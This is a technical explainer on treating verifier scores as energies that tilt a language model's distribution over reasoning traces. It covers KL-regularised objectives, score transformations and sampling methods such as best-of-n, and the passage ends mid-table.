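# Verifier scores as an energy function over the reasoning of language models

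## Language models, verifiers and energy functions

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a mathematics problem or a programming task, it can write many different lines of reasoning, some right and some wrong, and a second program, the verifier, can score each one. An energy function, an older idea from statistical physics, assigns a number to every possible state of a system, and states with low numbers are the likely ones. If the negative of the verifier's score is treated as an energy, the language model and the verifier together define a probability distribution over lines of reasoning. Methods that physicists and statisticians developed for such distributions can then be applied to getting better answers from a language model.

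### The probability of a trace

Language models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, a neural network computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

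Call the problem x, and call one complete sampled response, with its reasoning steps and final answer, a trace y (papers also say "trajectory"). Write π₀ for the base model, meaning the language model before any verifier comes into play. The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything that precedes it:

π₀(y | x) = π₀(y₁ | x) × π₀(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π₀(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

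*Thinking into the Future* (2026) stresses that left to right is only one way to break up the probability of a text, but nearly all language models generate text this way. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it, and it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If every token of a 1,000-token trace had probability 0.9, the whole trace would have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Software therefore stores the natural logarithm, about −105 in this case, and adds the tokens' log probabilities instead of multiplying their probabilities.

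Anyone who has the model's weights can compute the probability it assigns to any trace, including one a human wrote. A customer whose interface to the model returns only text can sample traces but cannot compute their probabilities. Some methods that treat verifier scores as an energy function need those probabilities.

### What a verifier measures

A verifier is anything that gives a trace a score r, where higher is better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides verifiers into symbolic ones, learned ones and hybrids, such as one that runs the tests and then has a learned judge rate the explanation. It also matters how much of the trace the score depends on.

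Exact checkers are ordinary programs. Some extract the final answer and compare it with an answer key, and others run submitted code against unit tests. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that a formal proof establishes its formal statement. The score is usually 1 or 0. These checkers follow an exact procedure, but their verdicts can still be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. It finds that rule-based answer checkers for mathematics are right at least 99 per cent of the time when they accept an answer, but on average reject 7 to 14 per cent of correct answers, typically over notation or formatting. On general-science questions they reject 42 to 65 per cent of correct answers. Even Lean does not check that the formal statement captures the intended problem. A checker that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish a sound derivation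 from a lucky guess, and *PRIME* (2026) finds this weakness in both rule-based and learned checkers.

Learned outcome scorers are models that predict whether a whole trace is correct. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) built one from GPT-3 family models for GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems. The only training signal was whether each sampled solution reached the correct final answer. At test time, the system sampled many solutions and output the one with the highest score. After training, such a scorer needs no answer key, and it gives a graded score rather than a checker's yes or no.

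Step-by-step scorers, or process reward models, rate each step of the reasoning. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had human labellers mark the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, gathered about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, and trained a model to predict them. To compare whole solutions they still needed one number for each, and they took the product of the step probabilities, which is the model's probability that every step is correct. Four steps at 0.95 and one at 0.10 give 0.08, so one bad step sinks the trace. (Twenty steps at 0.95 give only 0.36. The product penalises length as well, which is less obviously a good thing.)

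*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) tested ways of choosing the best of 100 solutions to problems from recent school and competition exams. The solutions came from a generator fine-tuned from GPT-4. The step scorer chose a correct solution for 72.9 per cent of problems, compared with 63.8 per cent for an outcome scorer and 61.3 per cent for a majority vote over final answers. The two scorers were trained on different data, so that gap alone is weak evidence for step supervision, but a smaller experiment that varied only the kind of supervision also favoured it. The drawback is that every step score comes from a learned model. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that an outcome reward is reliable when the checker is trustworthy but doesn't show which steps helped, while step rewards are denser but can be biased or exploited.

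### Five traces

Suppose the base model can write five programs for one programming problem, and the verifier's score is how many of three unit tests a program passes.

| Trace | Base probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 |
| C | 0.09 | 2 |
| D | 0.01 | 3 |
| E | about 0.000001 | 3 |

(The first four probabilities add to one because E's probability, one in a million, is lost in rounding.) This is a toy example, since no real trace of useful length has a probability anywhere near 0.60, but the problem it shows is realistic. The most probable program fails every test, the average score of a sample is 0.51, and of the two perfect programs, one is rare and the other is so rare that ordinary sampling will almost never produce it.

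### Energy, temperature and the normalising constant

In physics the Boltzmann distribution gives the probability of finding a system in each of its states when its surroundings hold it at a fixed temperature. Write U(y) for the energy of state y, with the temperature already folded in. Then

p(y) = exp(−U(y)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−U(y′)) over every possible state y′.

Z is the normalising constant, or partition function, which makes the probabilities add to one. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) shows that much of the field fits this formula. In the softmax, for example, the energy of each possible next token is its logit with the sign reversed, and Z is a sum over the vocabulary. A whole language model also fits, with U(y) = −log π₀(y | x) and Z equal to 1, because a product of normalised probabilities is already normalised. Under this definition,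 trace A has an energy of 0.51, D has 4.61 and E has 13.8.

Changing the energies of whole traces, for instance by adding a term for the verifier's score, means that the normalizing constant Z is no longer 1, and computing it requires summing over every possible text. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin et al., 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and continuations of 40 tokens, so its Z had 50,096⁴⁰ terms, or about 10¹⁸⁸. Reasoning traces can run to thousands of tokens, which would give Z far more terms.

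Fortunately one can know the ratio of two probabilities without knowing either of them. Divide p(y) by p(y′) and Z cancels:

p(y) / p(y′) = exp(U(y′) − U(y))

A state with energy 2 is e³, or about 20, times as probable as a state with energy 5. If these are the only two states, their probabilities are about 0.95 and 0.05. If there are also a million other states with energy 5, the probabilities fall to about 0.00002 and 0.000001, but the ratio is still about 20. So a method that only compares traces with one another does not need the normalizing constant Z.

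Temperature sets how strongly energy differences affect probability. For a verifier, it is the constant β that divides the score, so a score r contributes −r/β to the energy. One extra point of score multiplies a trace's relative probability by exp(1/β), which is 1.1 at β = 10, 2.7 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.25. When β is low, the verifier's score can therefore outweigh the base model's probabilities.

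There is no natural value for it. LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006), in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, warn that energies from separately trained models come in arbitrary units, with no guarantee that the scales match, and a count of unit tests has no built-in rate of exchange with a log-probability. β is that rate, and somebody has to choose it. (Notation varies. LeCun and colleagues use β for the inverse of a temperature, and Dai and Du write λ for what is β here. The "sampling temperature" setting of a chatbot is something else again: it divides the logits of one token at a time.)

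The last definition is a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler, of q from p is

KL(q ‖ p) = the sum over y of q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

The divergence is measured in nats when it uses natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It also depends on the order of the distributions. If q gives A, B, C and D a quarter each and p is the base model, KL(q ‖ p) is 0.80 nats and KL(p ‖ q) is 0.46. For a model that produces only one trace, the divergence from the base model is that trace's negative log-probability under the base model. This is 0.5 nats for a model that always answers A, 4.6 for one that always answers D, and 13.8 for one that always answers E. D and E have the same score, but always answering E requires a much larger change from the base model.

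### From gases to language models

Ludwig Boltzmann arrived at his distribution in 1868 while studying gases in thermal equilibrium, and Josiah Willard Gibbs gave it its general modern form in 1902. An early use in machine learning was the Hopfield network, a set of binary units with symmetric connections and a single energy for the whole network. When the units update at random instead of by a fixed rule, the network becomes a Boltzmann machine, and over time it visits each state with the frequency given by the Boltzmann distribution.

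In a 2006 tutorial, LeCun and colleagues defined energy as a measure of how badly an input and a candidate answer fit together, which need not correspond to a probability. Prediction means finding the answer with the lowest energy, and the energies of the other answers do not matter as long as they are higher. They advised avoiding probabilistic modelling when the application does not require it, because the normalizing constant Z takes so much computation. Picking the top-scoring trace from a batch is energy-based prediction in this sense, with the search limited to the batch.

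Deng and colleagues kept a trained language model fixed and multiplied its probability for each text by exp(−U), where U is the energy. The energy only had to correct the language model's errors, which is why they called the approach "residual". They trace the formula to work from 2001. They trained the energy network to distinguish human-written continuations from machine-written ones. To generate text, they drew a batch of continuations from the language model and picked one with probability proportional to exp(−U). The combined model predicted held-out text better than the ordinary language models they compared it with, and human raters preferred its text.

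The formula must include the language model. If the scores of the toy example were the only energies, at β = 1, a perfect program would have a weight of e³, about 20. But each of the 10¹⁸⁸ possible 40-token strings would have a weight of at least 1, so nearly all the probability would go to gibberish.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn reward, reached the same formula through a different derivation. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, attaches to each step an imaginary yes-or-no variable for "this step was optimal" and sets the probability of yes to exp(reward), which requires rewards to be zero or below. Given a yes at every step, the probability of a sequence of actions is proportional to its original probability times the exponential of its total reward. Levine presents this as a tidier formulation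 of earlier work on optimal control. He also notes that where actions have random consequences, a single lucky outcome can dominate the calculation, so the resulting behaviour seeks out extreme risks. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) also criticises the framing, on the view that the real task is learning to control an unknown system. The risk-seeking defect mostly goes away for a model writing out a solution, since appending a token to a text has only one possible result.

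Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, applied this to language models. Fine-tuning on a reward usually maximises the average score r minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. They showed that the exact optimum is a Bayesian posterior, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. This posterior is the tilted distribution, the base model reweighted by the score. Without the KL term, the optimum puts all its probability on the top-scoring traces, which in the toy example are D and E, and any split between them is optimal.

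The more useful part of their argument is arguably the separation between choosing the target distribution and sampling from it, since either can go wrong while the other goes well. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) treat reasoning tasks this way in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, where they multiply the base model's probability by a verifier's prediction of correctness.

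### Sorting traces or changing them

The discussion so far treats a trace as a finished object with a score. In 100 samples from the toy model, D turns up at least once with probability 63 per cent, and the verifier can then pick it out. E turns up with probability about one in ten thousand. We can't tell from the scores of A, B, C and D that E exists, let alone which tokens of A we would have to change to reach it.

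Energies in physics often give a direction as well as a ranking. The height of a hillside shows which of two points is lower, and its slope shows which way to move. Text has no such slope because its tokens are discrete, which is why Deng and colleagues had to rule out gradient-based sampling. A count of passed tests gives even less guidance, because most small edits to a program leave the count unchanged or reduce it to zero. Possible workarounds include using a step scorer to find where a solution first goes wrong, or working with the network's hidden states or weights, which are continuous. The value of treating a verifier's score as an energy depends largely on whether the score can supply a direction in which to change a trace, or can only sort the traces that a model already produces.

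## How a verifier's score becomes an energy

The tilted distribution is the exact optimum of the usual fine-tuning objective, as Korbak and colleagues showed. For each problem, the aim is to find the distribution π over traces that maximises

J(π) = (average score of traces drawn from π) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here β is the number of points subtracted from the score for each nat of divergence from the base model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, traces this objective to work on optimal control from 2005 and 2007, which researchers adopted for language models in 2019. The proof that the tilted distribution is optimal takes a few lines and also gives the exact amount by which every other distribution falls short.

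### The derivation

Write out the KL divergence as a sum and gather everything under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β × the sum over y of π(y) log( π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)) )

The inner denominator, π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), is the base probability reweighted by the score. These reweighted values do not add to one. Their sum is Z, so each of them equals Z π*(y), where π* is the tilted distribution. Substitute that and split the logarithm:

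J(π) = −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z

The first term is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π*. The second term does not depend on π. So π* is the unique maximiser, and the objective's maximum value is β log Z.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that the same step underlies variational inference, in which statisticians approximate a distribution that is hard to work with by the closest member of a simpler family. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula another way. It adds a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one, sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, and solves. This finds the optimum but doesn't show how much worse other distributions are. The rewritten objective shows that any other distribution π falls short of the optimum by exactly β KL(π ‖ π*), which matters because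 a real model will rarely match π* exactly.

In the toy example, programs A to D pass 0, 1, 2 and 3 tests, and the very rare program E also passes all 3. At β = 1, Z is about 2.28, so the highest possible value of J is log 2.28, or 0.82. The base model's J is 0.51, its average score, because it has no divergence penalty. A model that always answers D scores 3 but has a divergence penalty of 4.61, so its J is −1.61, which is worse than the base model's.

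### Total energy and the verifier's share of it

Take the negative logarithm of π* and drop log Z, which is the same for every trace. What remains is the energy:

U(y) = −log π₀(y) − r(y)/β

The first part comes from the base model and the second from the verifier. Both are called "energy" in the literature, so it helps to distinguish them.

| Trace | −log π₀ | Verifier's term, β = 1 | Total energy, β = 1 | Probability, β = 1 | Probability, β = 0.5 |
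|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| B | 1.20 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| C | 2.41 | −2 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| D | 4.61 | −3 | 1.61 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| E | 13.82 | −3 | 10.82 | 0.000009 | 0.00003 |

D and E tie for best on the verifier's term alone. B is the best trace by total energy at β = 1, even though its program fails two tests out of three, because D's two extra passed tests do not make up for D being thirty times rarer than B. Halving β doubles the verifier's term, which puts C first. D takes the lead once β drops below about 0.46.

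Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the average score from 1.20 to 2.05 and increases the divergence from the base model from 0.38 to 1.64 nats. At very high β, the tilted distribution is nearly the base model. Among all distributions with an average score of 1.20, the tilted one at β = 1 has the smallest divergence from the base model, because any with the same average and a smaller divergence would have a higher J. Choosing β therefore amounts to choosing an average score and taking the distribution closest to the base model that achieves it.

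For a pass/fail verifier, Dymetman suggests choosing a target pass rate and calculating β from it. Tilting multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β). If the base model passes 10 per cent of the time, its odds are 1 to 9. A 90 per cent pass rate means odds of 9 to 1, which are 81 times higher, so β must be 1/log 81, or about 0.23. For 99 per cent, β is about 0.15. A target pass rate is easier to discuss than a value of β, but the base model's pass rate usually varies from problem to problem, so one β gives a different final pass rate on each.

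Z is also the average of exp(r/β) over traces from the base model, so one can estimate it by sampling. The estimate gets worse as β falls. At β = 0.25, D supplies 85 per cent of Z, but about 82 per cent of 20-sample batches contain no D and would therefore put Z far too low.

### Which changes to a score matter

Dymetman's version of the proof assumes that scores have an upper bound, which guarantees a finite Z. Test counts and probabilities have such a bound. If a scorer awarded a point for every reasoning step, with no cap, Z might be infinite. The sum would diverge if longer traces gained weight faster than they lost probability, and there would then be no target distribution.

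Adding the same constant to every score for one problem leaves the probabilities of its traces unchanged, because it multiplies each weight and Z by the same factor. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two scores equivalent when they differ only by a function of the problem, and show that equivalent scores have the same optimal policy. A verifier can therefore score traces for easy problems too high without harm, as long as it raises the score of every trace for the same problem by the same amount.

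Rescaling the scores changes the tilted distribution, but adjusting β can undo the change. For example, doubling the test counts at β = 1 gives the β = 0.5 column of the table. Replacing the scores with their squares or logarithms preserves the ranking of traces, so best-of-n still picks the same winner, but it changes the tilted distribution in a way that generally no choice of β can undo. Defining an energy therefore requires the sizes of the gaps between scores to be meaningful, not just their order.

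### Scores that are probabilities

For a verifier that outputs a probability of correctness there is a principled answer. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from what one would like to sample: traces from the base model, given that they are good. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | good) is proportional to π₀(y) × p(good | y)

For this to match the tilted distribution, the score must be log p(good | y), with β = 1. Other values of β raise p(good | y) to the power 1/β. The probability itself and the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), which many trained classifiers output directly, seem equally natural as scores. All three scores rank traces identically. The table gives the factor by which each one, at β = 1, favours the better of two traces.

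| Score | 0.01 against 0.10 | 0.10 against 0.90 | 0.99 against 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability p | 1.09 | 2.2 | 1.01 |
| log p | 10 | 9 | 1.01 |
| Log-odds | 11 | 81 | 10 |

The last column is Wang and colleagues' own example. With log-odds, going from an excellent response to a slightly better one multiplies the relative probability by ten, but probably no learned scorer can reliably tell those two apart. The raw probability has the opposite problem and barely separates a hopeless trace from a poor one.

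Lightman and colleagues scored whole solutions by the product of their step probabilities, which can also be converted to an energy. The logarithm of the product is a sum with one term per step, so each step contributes separately to the energy. This approach assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, so that traces rated 0.9 are correct nine times in ten, but learned verifiers are often miscalibrated.

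### Pass or fail

An exact checker is the extreme case, where a pass means the trace is certainly correct and a fail means it is certainly wrong. Then log p is 0 for passing traces and minus infinity for failing ones, so the target is the base model with the failing traces removed. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Multiplying the probability of every text that contains a curse by zero leaves the relative probabilities of the other texts unchanged.

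Coding a pass as 1 and a fail as 0 gives the same result in the limit as β approaches zero. Every passing trace gains a factor of exp(1/β) over every failing one, so the probability of failing traces approaches zero. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model and proves that it is the closest to the base model of all distributions that always pass. This determines how probability is split between D and E, which the average score alone does not. However small β becomes, D stays 10,000 times as probable as E, because that is their ratio in the base model.

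The limit is awkward to aim at directly because a softmax gives every token some positive probability. An ordinary language model therefore always leaves some probability on failing traces, and its KL divergence from the filtered model is infinite. Any positive β avoids the infinity, but when the optimum is out of reach, a very small β makes J give more weight to pass rate than to resemblance to the filtered model. Dymetman compares two imperfect models in an example with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One model is valid 93 per cent of the time and closely resembles the filtered model. The other is valid 98 per cent of the time but puts 88 per cent of its probability on a single output. Once β falls below about 0.06, the second model has the higher J.

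### Preferences and several verifiers at once

Many learned scorers are trained on pairs of responses and a human's choice between them, without labels of correctness. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, the data determine the scores for each problem up to an unknown constant. This constant cancels in plain tilting, but it rules out the fix from the last table, because log σ(r) depends on the constant.

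Wang and colleagues get around this by choosing a reference response for each prompt and defining "good" as "preferred to the reference". The score becomes log σ(r − r_ref), in which the offset cancels. It rises roughly linearly below the reference and flattens above it. The reference was a canned refusal for harmlessness and the 85th percentile of scores among 64 samples per prompt for helpfulness. In 2024 they tested this by tuning PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, against reward models of 220 million parameters. The transformed scores gave larger joint gains in helpfulness and harmlessness than the raw ones at every KL level, as measured by an outside evaluator model. These were chat tasks rather than reasoning problems, so the experiment supports transforming scores in general but not any particular transformation for mathematics.

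Energies add, so several verifiers can be combined by summing their terms, each with its own temperature, as Dai and Du describe. For pass/fail checks at low temperature, the sum acts as a logical AND, so only traces that pass every check remain. For graded scores, the result again depends on the scale. Suppose one response has a 0.9 chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has a 0.45 chance on the first and 0.99 on the second. The two have exactly equal summed log-odds, because the second response's near-certainty on one property offsets its probable failure on the other. Summing log-probabilities instead favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. Wang and colleagues show that this second sum is the log-probability of being good on both properties if the two judgements are independent given the prompt and response. This is a strong assumption for verifiers with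 similar training data. In the worst case, the second verifier is a copy of the first, and adding it has the same effect as halving β.

### The model's own likelihood as the score

The score does not have to come from outside. Set r(y) = log π₀(y) and β = 1/(α − 1) for some α above 1, and the tilted distribution becomes

π₀(y) × exp((α − 1) log π₀(y)) / Z = π₀(y)^α / Z

This is the power distribution, which *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed as a target for reasoning tasks. The paper reported that sampling from it by Markov chain, without any verifier, can rival reinforcement learning. A trace that is twice as probable as another under the base model is four times as probable at α = 2 and sixteen times at α = 4.

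That helps only if the base model's probable traces are the correct ones, and among the five programs they are not. Squaring the probabilities raises the probability of A, which fails every test, from 0.60 to 0.79, and lowers that of D from 0.01 to 0.0002.

The power distribution differs from low-temperature decoding, though people often confuse the two. Low-temperature decoding is the chatbot setting that divides each token's logits by a constant. When that constant is 1/α, it raises each next-token probability to the power α and renormalises, one token at a time. Dai and Du give an example that shows the difference at α = 2. A response can begin with token A, which leads to one possible response with probability 0.4, or with token B, which leads to three possible responses with probability 0.2 each.

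Low-temperature decoding squares the first-token probabilities, giving 0.4² = 0.16 for A and 0.6² = 0.36 for B, so it chooses B 69 per cent of the time. The power distribution squares the probability of each whole response and then adds up the results, giving 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for B, so it chooses A 57 per cent of the time. In the base model, the A response is twice as probable as any one of the B responses. The power distribution raises that ratio to four, while low-temperature decoding reduces it to 1.33 (0.31 against 0.23).

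*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains why low-temperature decoding does not sample from the power distribution. It assigns a trace the probability π₀(y)^α divided by a product of per-token normalising constants, which depend on the text so far. After A the constant is 1, because there is nothing left to choose. After B it is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3, and dividing by 1/3 triples the weight of every B response. The mismatch can be arbitrarily large. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a different paper from Karan and Du's of the same title, constructs two-token cases in which low-temperature decoding almost never picks the first token that the power distribution favours.

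Karan and Du argue that the global version suits reasoning because some tokens look likely on average but lead only to mediocre continuations. However, *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) notes that drawing even one token exactly from the power distribution requires summing over every possible completion of the text, whereas low-temperature decoding needs only the logits the model has already computed.

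### The reward that a tuned model implies

The formula also runs backwards. Solve it for the score:

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β log Z

Given a base model and a tuned one, the log-ratio of the tuned model's probabilities to the base model's is a score for which the tuned model is the exact optimum. For the five programs at β = 1, the log-ratios for A to D are −0.82, 0.18, 1.18 and 2.18, which are the test counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 minus log Z. Subtracting log Z doesn't change the optimum, for the reasons above. The scale of the recovered scores depends on the assumed β, because the two models determine only the ratio r/β. Assuming β = 0.5 would give scores half as large.

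Rafailov and colleagues built a training method, direct preference optimisation, on this inversion. Substitute the log-ratio for the score in the Bradley–Terry model and log Z, being the same for both responses, drops out. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

σ( β log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)) )

Every term in that expression can be computed from the two models, so one can adjust the weights of π directly until it predicts the recorded preferences. This requires neither fitting a separate reward model nor sampling from the model during training. They also proved, under mild conditions, that this loses no generality, because every class of equivalent scores contains one member of log-ratio form, found by subtracting β log Z. In their 2023 experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method did at least as well as existing ones, including reinforcement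 learning with PPO, at summarising, dialogue and controlling sentiment.

### Is the reading empty?

An obvious objection to this description is that it fits every model and therefore explains nothing. Any distribution that gives every trace a positive probability is a Boltzmann distribution with energy −log p. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, construct an explicit one-to-one mapping between models that generate text token by token and models that assign energies to whole texts. The log-ratio also defines a reward for any pair of models, so a model fine-tuned on sea shanties is the exact optimum of some reward, and so is a model with corrupted weights.

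Calling a finished model "energy-based" does not describe how it behaves. The term is informative when someone fixes π₀, r and β first and the distribution follows from them. Zhu and Lu (2026) do this in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, using the pretrained model as the prior over reasoning traces and a preference model or checker as the tilt.

A target distribution π* specified in advance stays the same however much computation the sampler uses. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) contrasts this with best-of-n, which behaves roughly like tilting with a β that shrinks as n grows, so drawing more samples changes the distribution being sampled. More computation brings a sampler for π* closer to the same distribution. If the answers are still bad after a long run, the problem is the verifier, the base model or β rather than the sampler.

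Z cancels from the ratio of two traces, as in any Boltzmann distribution. What remains is

π*(y) / π*(y′) = ( π₀(y) / π₀(y′) ) × exp( (r(y) − r(y′)) / β )

and both factors are available to anyone who can run the model and the verifier. D is a sixtieth as probable as A in the base model, three extra tests multiply that by 20, and so D is a third as probable as A under the target. Because the two factors are separate, one can also replace the verifier and keep the model, or the reverse, without redoing the other half. The energies of a finished model, by themselves, offer no such seam.

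Korbak and colleagues conceded in 2022 that this reading gave little help in choosing settings such as β. They also conceded that it did not account for a regularity in training runs, where the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Arguably, it does explain part of that regularity. Suppose that scores under the base model follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. Tilting then raises the average score by s²/β and produces a divergence of s²/(2β²) nats from the base model. The gain is therefore s times the square root of twice the divergence, which matches the reported pattern. The explanation is incomplete because a training run need not pass through the tilted distributions.

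The exponential form is still a choice, because it comes from measuring distance with the KL divergence. Dai and Du show that other divergences lead to other families, including power laws with heavier tails and distributions that give some outcomes zero probability. Under a different divergence, the same base model and verifier would define a different target.

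## Choosing among finished samples

A language model can sample directly from the base distribution π₀ but not from the tilted distribution π*, because sampling from π*, like sampling from the power distribution, would require a sum over completions for every token. The simplest workaround is to draw n complete traces independently from the base model, score them all, and use the scores to choose which one to return. The distribution of the returned trace depends on the selection rule, and only some rules make it approach π* as n grows.

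### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is a standard technique for estimating averages under one distribution from samples of another. Each sample gets a weight equal to the ratio of its two probabilities. Here that ratio, π*(y)/π₀(y), is exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Dividing each weight by the total for the batch cancels the unknown Z. The self-normalised version of the method has three steps:

1. Draw traces y₁, …, yₙ from the base model.
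2. Give each one the weight wᵢ = exp(r(yᵢ)/β).
3. Return trace i with probability wᵢ divided by the sum of all n weights.

The base probabilities have cancelled as well, so this works even with a model whose interface returns only text.

With n = 1 the method returns an ordinary base sample, and as n grows the distribution of the returned trace approaches π*. A trace with a large weight also raises the total weight of its batch, so small batches return high-scoring traces less often than sampling from π* would. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence of π* from the returned distribution is at most log(1 + v/n), where v is the variance of the weights divided by the square of their mean, and that the 1/n rate cannot be improved in general. For the five toy programs at β = 1, v is 1.26, so the bound for four samples is 0.27 nats, compared with an actual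 divergence of 0.075 nats.

### Voting on the answer

Often only the final answer matters. Majority voting returns the most common final answer among n traces, which estimates the most probable answer under the base model. Weighted voting adds up the weights exp(r/β) of the traces that reach each answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Faria and Smith derive weighted voting from importance sampling, in which an answer's share of the total weight estimates its probability under π*. As n grows, weighted voting converges to the most probable answer under π*, whereas step 3 above still returns random draws.

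Suppose nine traces reach three different answers, and a learned scorer estimates the probability p that each trace is correct. Five traces reach 12 and score 0.3 each, three reach 15 and score 0.7 each, and one reaches 20 and scores 0.9. A majority vote returns 12. Using log p as the score at β = 1 makes each weight equal to p, so the totals are 1.5, 2.1 and 0.9, and the weighted vote returns 15. Taking the single highest-scoring trace returns 20. Lowering β to 0.2 makes each weight equal to p⁵, and the weighted vote then also returns 20, with a total of 0.59 against 0.50 for 15.

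Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, point out that weighted voting has a Bayesian reading when the verifier is calibrated. At β = 1 it estimates how the base model's correct traces divide among the answers. It is less obvious that one should maximise this quantity. If 20 really had a 0.9 chance of being right, it would be the best bet however rarely the model produced it. Voting makes more sense when the scores are noisy, because agreement between separate traces is evidence that a scorer looking at one trace at a time leaves out. (In the example at most one answer can be right, yet the scores for the three answers add up to 1.9.)

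### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling gives exact draws from π*, but the number of base samples it needs is unpredictable. Given an upper limit r_max on the score, it draws a trace y from π₀ and accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β); otherwise, it discards the trace and draws again. The probability of drawing and accepting a particular y is proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), which is the tilted distribution up to a constant.

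At β = 1, program A is accepted 5 per cent of the time, B 14 per cent, C 37 per cent and D always, and it takes 8.8 draws on average to get an accepted program. At β = 0.5, it takes 34. The average approaches 100 draws as β approaches zero, because only perfect programs are accepted in that limit and the base model writes one about once in a hundred attempts. Dai and Du note that for a pass/fail checker, the average in that limit is one divided by the pass rate. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that for scores between 0 and r_max, the number of draws needed can grow as fast as exp(r_max/β).

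In practice, the number of draws needs a cap. One option is to return a fresh base sample if every draw is rejected. With a cap of 20 draws at β = 1, every draw is rejected 9 per cent of the time, so the output is a mixture of 91 per cent π* and 9 per cent π₀.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring trace in the batch. It has no β, and it uses only the order of the scores. Suppose first that scores are continuous, so that ties never happen, and let F(r) be the share of base samples that score no higher than r. For y to win, one of the n draws must be y and the other n − 1 must all score lower. Any of the n draws could be the winning one, so the density of the returned trace is

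n π₀(y) F(r(y))^(n−1)

The last factor equals exp((n − 1) log F(r(y))). Best-of-n is therefore the tilted distribution for a different score, log F(r), at temperature β = 1/(n − 1). This score is the logarithm of the trace's quantile among base samples. It is 0 at the top, −0.7 at the median and −4.6 at the first percentile. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, observe that the logarithm is steep at the bottom and nearly flat at the top, so best-of-n does more to avoid bad traces than to find excellent ones.

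The same substitution gives the KL divergence from the base model. The quantile u = F(r(y)) of a base sample is uniform between 0 and 1, and best-of-n changes its density to n uⁿ⁻¹. The average of log u under that density is −1/n. So

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. It grows slowly because each doubling of n adds at most log 2, or 0.69 nats.

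Many papers quoted this formula as exact for language models. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound when individual outputs have appreciable probability. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even if best-of-n always returned the better output, its divergence from the original model would be only 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Tied scores also loosen the bound. With a pass/fail checker and random tie-breaking, the divergence cannot exceed −log of the pass rate, which is 2.3 nats for a model that passes 10 per cent of the time.

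For discrete scores, the chance that all n draws score at most r is F(r)ⁿ, so the chance that the best score is exactly r is F(r)ⁿ − F(r′)ⁿ, where r′ is the next score down. Best-of-4 therefore returns program B with probability 0.9⁴ − 0.6⁴ = 0.53. The table compares this with the other distributions.

| Trace | Base model | Weighted pick from 4, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 1 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
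| A | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
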